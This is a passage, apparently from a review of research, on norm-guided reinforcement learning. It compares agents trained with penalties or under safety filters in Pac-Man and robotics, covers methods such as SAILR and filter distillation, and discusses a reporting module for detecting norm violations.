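The initial task values may strengthen the link between violations and lost games. If an untried move and a permitted one both have a norm value of 0, the agent chooses the one with the higher task value. The untried move's task value is also 0, which is lower than the permitted moves' values when the agent expects to win, but higher when it expects to lose. An agent with gaps in its table would therefore be most likely to break a norm when the game is going badly.

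The agent may also not have finished learning in states it has visited. A penalty several moves ahead reaches earlier states only through repeated updates, so the agent may learn not to eat a ghost long before it learns not to enter a corridor where it will have to eat one. More training helps with both problems, as the fall from 118 ghosts to 37.4 suggests. A neural network also helps, because a penalty in one state lowers the value of similar moves in other states.

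Training can't remove a violation that the agent can't avoid. Running the same agent under a filter gives a rough estimate of how many violations are unavoidable. The filter removes those that were avoidable at the last move. The rest are deadlocks or events that the supervisor doesn't detect. In the miniature maze, the filter removed 141 of 142 violations. In the full maze, where two ghosts can trap Pac-Man, it removed 13 of 34.

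### Agents that only trained under a filter

Neufeld trained agents in the miniature maze with a filter that prevents violations and then removed it, once with the vegan norm alone and once with an added ban on the power pellet. These agents learned a task value but no norm value.

| Norms enforced in training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
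| Vegan | Off | 54.8% | 223.44 | 0.478 |
| Vegan | On | 80.5% | 417.41 | 0.138 |
| Vegan, power pellet off limits | Off | 58.3% | 226.16 | 0.302 |
| Vegan, power pellet off limits | On | 81.2% | 400.60 | 0 |

Without the filter, the first agent ate more than three times as many ghosts as the norm-trained agent (0.142) and won far fewer games. It had never tried the forbidden moves in training, so their task values were still 0. The agent with the extra ban had to enter the power pellet's cell before it could eat a ghost, but the filter had kept it out of that cell throughout training, so it hadn't learned the value of that move either.

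A norm-trained tabular agent also hasn't reliably learned to avoid forbidden moves in states it has rarely visited. But it can try a forbidden move in training and learn the penalty, whereas a filter-trained agent can't do so in any state where the filter blocks the move.

In the full maze, an agent trained this way ate 1.53 ghosts per game after the filter was removed, nearly as many as an agent that had never had a filter. Neufeld attributes this to deadlocks during training, in which the agent could still eat ghosts and earn points for them.

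### Removing filters in robotics and control

In robotics and other control problems, engineers use filters to prevent collisions and falls. These filters rely on models of motion or learned estimates of danger instead of written norms, but removing one raises the same question of whether the system still behaves safely.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a filter guarantees the safety of the action it lets through, not of the action the agent proposed, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the agent without the filter. Its method alternates between training steps that improve performance and blocks of steps that make the agent's own proposals safer.

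*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports the most direct recent test. In its hardest setting, three simulated agents had to reach their goals among four obstacles. The researchers gave the agents ordinary training on filtered data, then removed the filter. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for agents trained with IQL, which stays close to the actions in its stored data.

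The paper attributes the first failure to action aliasing. A filter may replace many dangerous proposals with the same safe action. These proposals then all lead to the same good outcome, so training doesn't reduce them. IQL is less exposed to this because it favors actions that were carried out, which the filter had made safe.

The remedy was distillation, in which the agent also learned to imitate a controller running under the filter. With distillation, neither algorithm produced any collisions in the training setting. The researchers then put 16 agents into the same space without further training. Without distillation, every episode had a collision, because the stored data contained no crowded near-collisions to learn from. With distillation, the collision rate was between 2% and 13%.

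Giving task reward more influence in training raised the share of goals reached from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%. It caused no collisions among three agents but increased them among 16. A test in the training setting alone would have missed this increase. Neufeld and Schiehl tested their Pac-Man agents only in the mazes used for training, so their results don't show how much the agents would still comply in a new maze.

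Another approach is to let the agent learn what each intervention costs. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, do this with a method called SAILR. It works as follows:

1. The learning agent proposes an action.
2. SAILR estimates how much more dangerous the action is than what a cautious backup policy would do.
3. If the extra danger is too high, the backup policy takes over and steers the agent to safety.
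4. In the data used for learning, the episode ends at the proposed action with a reward of −1.

Ordinary rewards in this set-up lie between 0 and 1, so every permitted course of action is worth at least 0, while a blocked action is worth −1. In filter-trained Pac-Man, by contrast, blocked moves were worth 0 and many permitted moves were worth less. SAILR keeps the agent safe during training and still teaches it to avoid blocked actions.

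Wagener and colleagues also prove a bound for the agent once the intervention mechanism is gone:

risk of the learned policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε

The risk is the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, and ε is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible total reward in the altered learning problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can reach 100. A policy that falls short by 1 point has lost only 1% of that maximum, but ε is then 1 and the bound no longer limits the risk. Unfinished learning can therefore undo the guarantee even when the agent performs its task well.

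In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods, and its final policies could run safely without intervention. Its theory doesn't transfer directly to norms, because it treats an accident, such as a robot falling over, as final. An agent that breaks a norm usually carries on and may break more. Also, no backup policy could keep the agent compliant in a deadlock.

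Other researchers keep the filter after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robot's policy trains and operates with the same filter, so it learns tactics that don't trigger unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the task reward has no safety term and the filter stays on in deployment. Because these agents learn to work with a filter, their results are not evidence that they could work without one.

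*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this approach with a theoretical result that training under a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. In two tasks with five runs each, the strictest of its filters allowed no safety violations during training. The filter-trained Pac-Man with the pellet ban is a modest example of similar success, since it won most of its games without eating a ghost, but only while the filter stayed on.

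### Learned values hide the norms

Even an agent that complies perfectly without its supervisor is harder to hold to account. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz made this objection in 2017 to any system that expresses ethics as a utility function. If something goes wrong and investigators have only the learned policy to examine, they may never find the cause.

Neufeld accepts the objection for norm-guided learning. If someone suspects that the agent broke a norm, they can run the supervisor on the state and action in question. If the supervisor finds no violation, either the suspicion was mistaken or the norms are too permissive, in which case the designer can correct them and retrain the agent. If the supervisor does find a violation, it can show which obligation went unmet, but not why the agent learned to choose that action. This check also depends on someone suspecting a violation in the first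 place.

Neufeld adds a reporting module that calls the supervisor back only when the agent picks an action with a stored violation count above zero. The supervisor then counts the violations each available action would cause, and the module saves a report with the facts, the norms, the available actions and those with the fewest violations.

This would avoid most of the prover runs a filter needs. Over 1,000 miniature games of 20 moves each, the later version of the supervisor would need 100,000 prover runs to filter five actions at every step. If the agent chose an action with a positive count 200 times, the reporting module would need 1,000 runs. It could also do these runs after the move, since the agent doesn't need the report before acting.

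At run time, the module needs the labels of the current state, a stored count for every action, and a copy of the norms and the theorem prover. A designer would have to send the state and action to another computer for the report if they wanted to remove the supervisor to save memory, or to run the agent on a device that can't run SPINdle.

The stored counts are the weak point because counts collected during training stay at 0 for actions the agent never tried. A tabular agent is also most likely to break a norm in states it rarely visited, so the module would miss many of the violations it is meant to catch. A precomputed violation table avoids this problem. It should also work for a deep agent, which has no table of states for storing counts, as long as something supplies the violation labels.

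Such a table can also do the filtering, so the theorem prover's running time is no longer a reason to leave the filter off. The designer might still prefer reports to filtering, for example so that the agent can commit one violation now to avoid two later.

In that case, the reports could be misleading. On the map with four dangerous areas, the merchant enters the second area on purpose. The step into the area has a violation count of 0, so the module reacts only in the next state, where every action breaks a norm. Its report would show a merchant in a deadlock that chose the least bad option, and the report for the first area, which the merchant could not avoid, would look much the same. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need a record of the earlier moves and of the norm values that led the merchant to enter.

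The module also depends on which moves the supervisor counts as violations. It would not have recorded the ghost that Pac-Man ate at the power pellet, because the supervisor gives that move a count of 0. Neufeld describes the module but reports no experiment with it, so how many violations it would catch in practice is unknown.
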